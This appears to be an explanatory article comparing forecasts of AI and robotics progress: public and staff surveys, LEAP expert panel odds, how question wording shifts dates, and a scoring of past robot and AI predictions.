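Anthropic surveyed the US public and its own staff in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of adults and 91% of staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These percentages are shares of respondents, not estimates of probability. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, large enough that chance can't explain the gap. Staff see new models early, but they also work for a company that profits if people expect rapid progress.

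*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a more systematic effort that has surveyed experts regularly since June 2025. The panel also includes superforecasters, most of whom ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament. Bazir reports the experts' odds on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's newer forecast of general AI.

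| Forecaster | When | Target | Forecast | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% expect it | Judgement |
| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% expect it | Judgement, with early access to models |
| Clark | May 2026 | People and AI together make a Nobel-winning discovery | By May 2027 | Recent pace of AI progress |
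| LEAP experts | 2025 | AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 20% by 2030; 60% by 2040 | Judgement |
| LEAP experts and superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2050 and 2047, if it happens this century | Judgement |

The panellists read the mathematics question in different ways. Some who gave low odds noted that the prize rules require at least two years' wait after publication, so they may have been forecasting the award rather than the proof. Those who gave high odds tended to take a broad view of what counts as substantial help.

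Clark's target is ambiguous in the same way. AlphaFold, whose developers won a Nobel Prize in 2024, already meets it if AI only has to contribute. If the discovery has to be new, it may be too early to tell by May 2027 whether it deserves a prize, since even the prize for AlphaFold 2 took four years.

### How definitions move the date

The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI will outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. A system could meet this standard without any physical ability, so the median answer of 2050 isn't a forecast of when physical work will be automated. It is a lower bound on that date only if robots need AI of this standard first.

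The 2050 median also assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, based on interpolating between the experts' median of 2050 and their 75% point of 2065.

The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades, even when the question covers physical work. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* discusses surveys that ask researchers when machines could do all tasks or all occupations. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks but not until 2116 for all occupations, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

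LEAP's three scenarios for 2030, quoted by Bayesian Investor, each combine progress in software with progress in robotics. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all five-day freelance programming jobs and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. Someone who expects the programming progress without the robotics progress has no matching scenario to choose. Even the slow scenario has robots unloading dishwashers in some homes, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that this baseline is contested.

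Forecasts about humanoids don't predict how much physical work will be automated either. RJ Scaringe, who runs the carmaker Rivian and chairs a factory-robot company, told CNN's *Elon Musk’s robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026) that the human form has nothing to do with manufacturing. If he is right, other machines could automate factories even if humanoid sales disappoint. Banks also disagree about those sales. Barclays forecasts $200 billion by 2035, according to CNN, while Goldman Sachs forecasts $38 billion, according to Cone and McLoughlin.

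In *Laborers and Movers*, the prediction platform Metaculus forecasts employment in 2027, 2030 and 2035. One of its professional forecasters points out that removing seven million jobs would take a lot of robots, so employment could hold up for years after robots can do the work.

### Forecasts that have come due

*The One Nine Thesis* (Rintamaki, 2026) set a deadline for robot reliability that is less than four weeks away, and robots will almost certainly miss it. Helix 2.5 finished 56% of its chores in unfamiliar homes, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41% of attempts on the Ember-0 test. GEN-1 reached 99%, but on selected tasks with practice data for each. Rintamaki was right about the growth in inputs. He thought developers could increase some of them more than a hundredfold within the year, starting from the 900 hours of egocentric video that the robot maker 1X had used. NVIDIA has since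 trained on over 400,000 hours.

Lee made a similar mistake. About six years before the debate with Cotra, he wrote that Starship's pavement delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Carmakers were also too optimistic about how soon self-driving would arrive.

Brooks has the longest public record. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he marks two more of his robot forecasts as correct, 18 months ahead of time. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, and none would carry parcels from a van to inside the front door. But "no earlier than" forecasts are easy to get right, because they fail only if something happens before the given date. A forecast of "not before 2028" would be correct even if the robot arrived in 2060.

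Brooks also judges for himself whether his predictions have held. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi would carry people between arbitrary points in a major US city before 2032. Waymo seems to have done this already, but Brooks argues that a service that needs remote staff isn't what companies promised. He does admit to errors in the other direction, saying he was "way too optimistic" about funding for research on elder care.

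Annual sales of industrial robots have stayed near 500,000 since 2021, in line with a cautious 2020 forecast by Deloitte. State of AI was too cautious about humanoid robots. It expected investment to fade because the robots weren't yet useful, but investment roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025 (*Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*). An older Pew Research Center canvass, *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs*, found near-universal agreement that robotics would advance hugely by 2025, but that prediction is too vague to score.

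General AI forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. In one case, LEAP's experts expected the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3.1 hours eighteen days after the survey opened.

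Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Applying the same correction to Neura's forecast of two to five years gives two to 15 years. But that correction is based on software, and promises about robots have slipped further. Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis within about a year, and seven years later there still aren't a million.

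These cases are a small, non-random sample, but the predicted dates have tended to be too early for robots in everyday use and too late for developments in investment, data and software.

### What would change the forecasts

Most forecasters combine several methods, so this table groups them by the one that seems to matter most.

| Method | Who relies on it | Evidence that would move the date most |
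|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated curves | Playground | Another year of results on unchanged tests, which would show whether the pace since September 2026 lasts |
| Data arithmetic | Goldberg; Paxton | A robot that is reliable in new homes after far less training data, or one that stops improving despite far more |
| Analogy with past technologies | Brooks; Lee | Repeat orders for humanoids, with falling prices and few repairs |
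| Feedback from AI research | Cotra; *AI 2027* | AI that greatly shortens the development of a physical part, such as a durable robot hand |
| Judgement | Company founders; surveys | The same people's record on earlier targets of the same kind |

Forecasts based on analogies would be the slowest to change after a laboratory result. Brooks argues that making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers, so most of the delay he expects would remain even after a perfect demonstration. Forecasts calculated from how much data robots need could change very quickly, because a single robot that learned efficiently would undermine the assumption that robots need as much data as language models.

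Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots factories build and how good the robots are. But if specialised machines took over more and more of the AI supply chain while humanoids stayed rare, Cotra would still count that as progress towards self-sufficiency, whereas Lee would take the shortage of humanoids as a sign that people remained essential.
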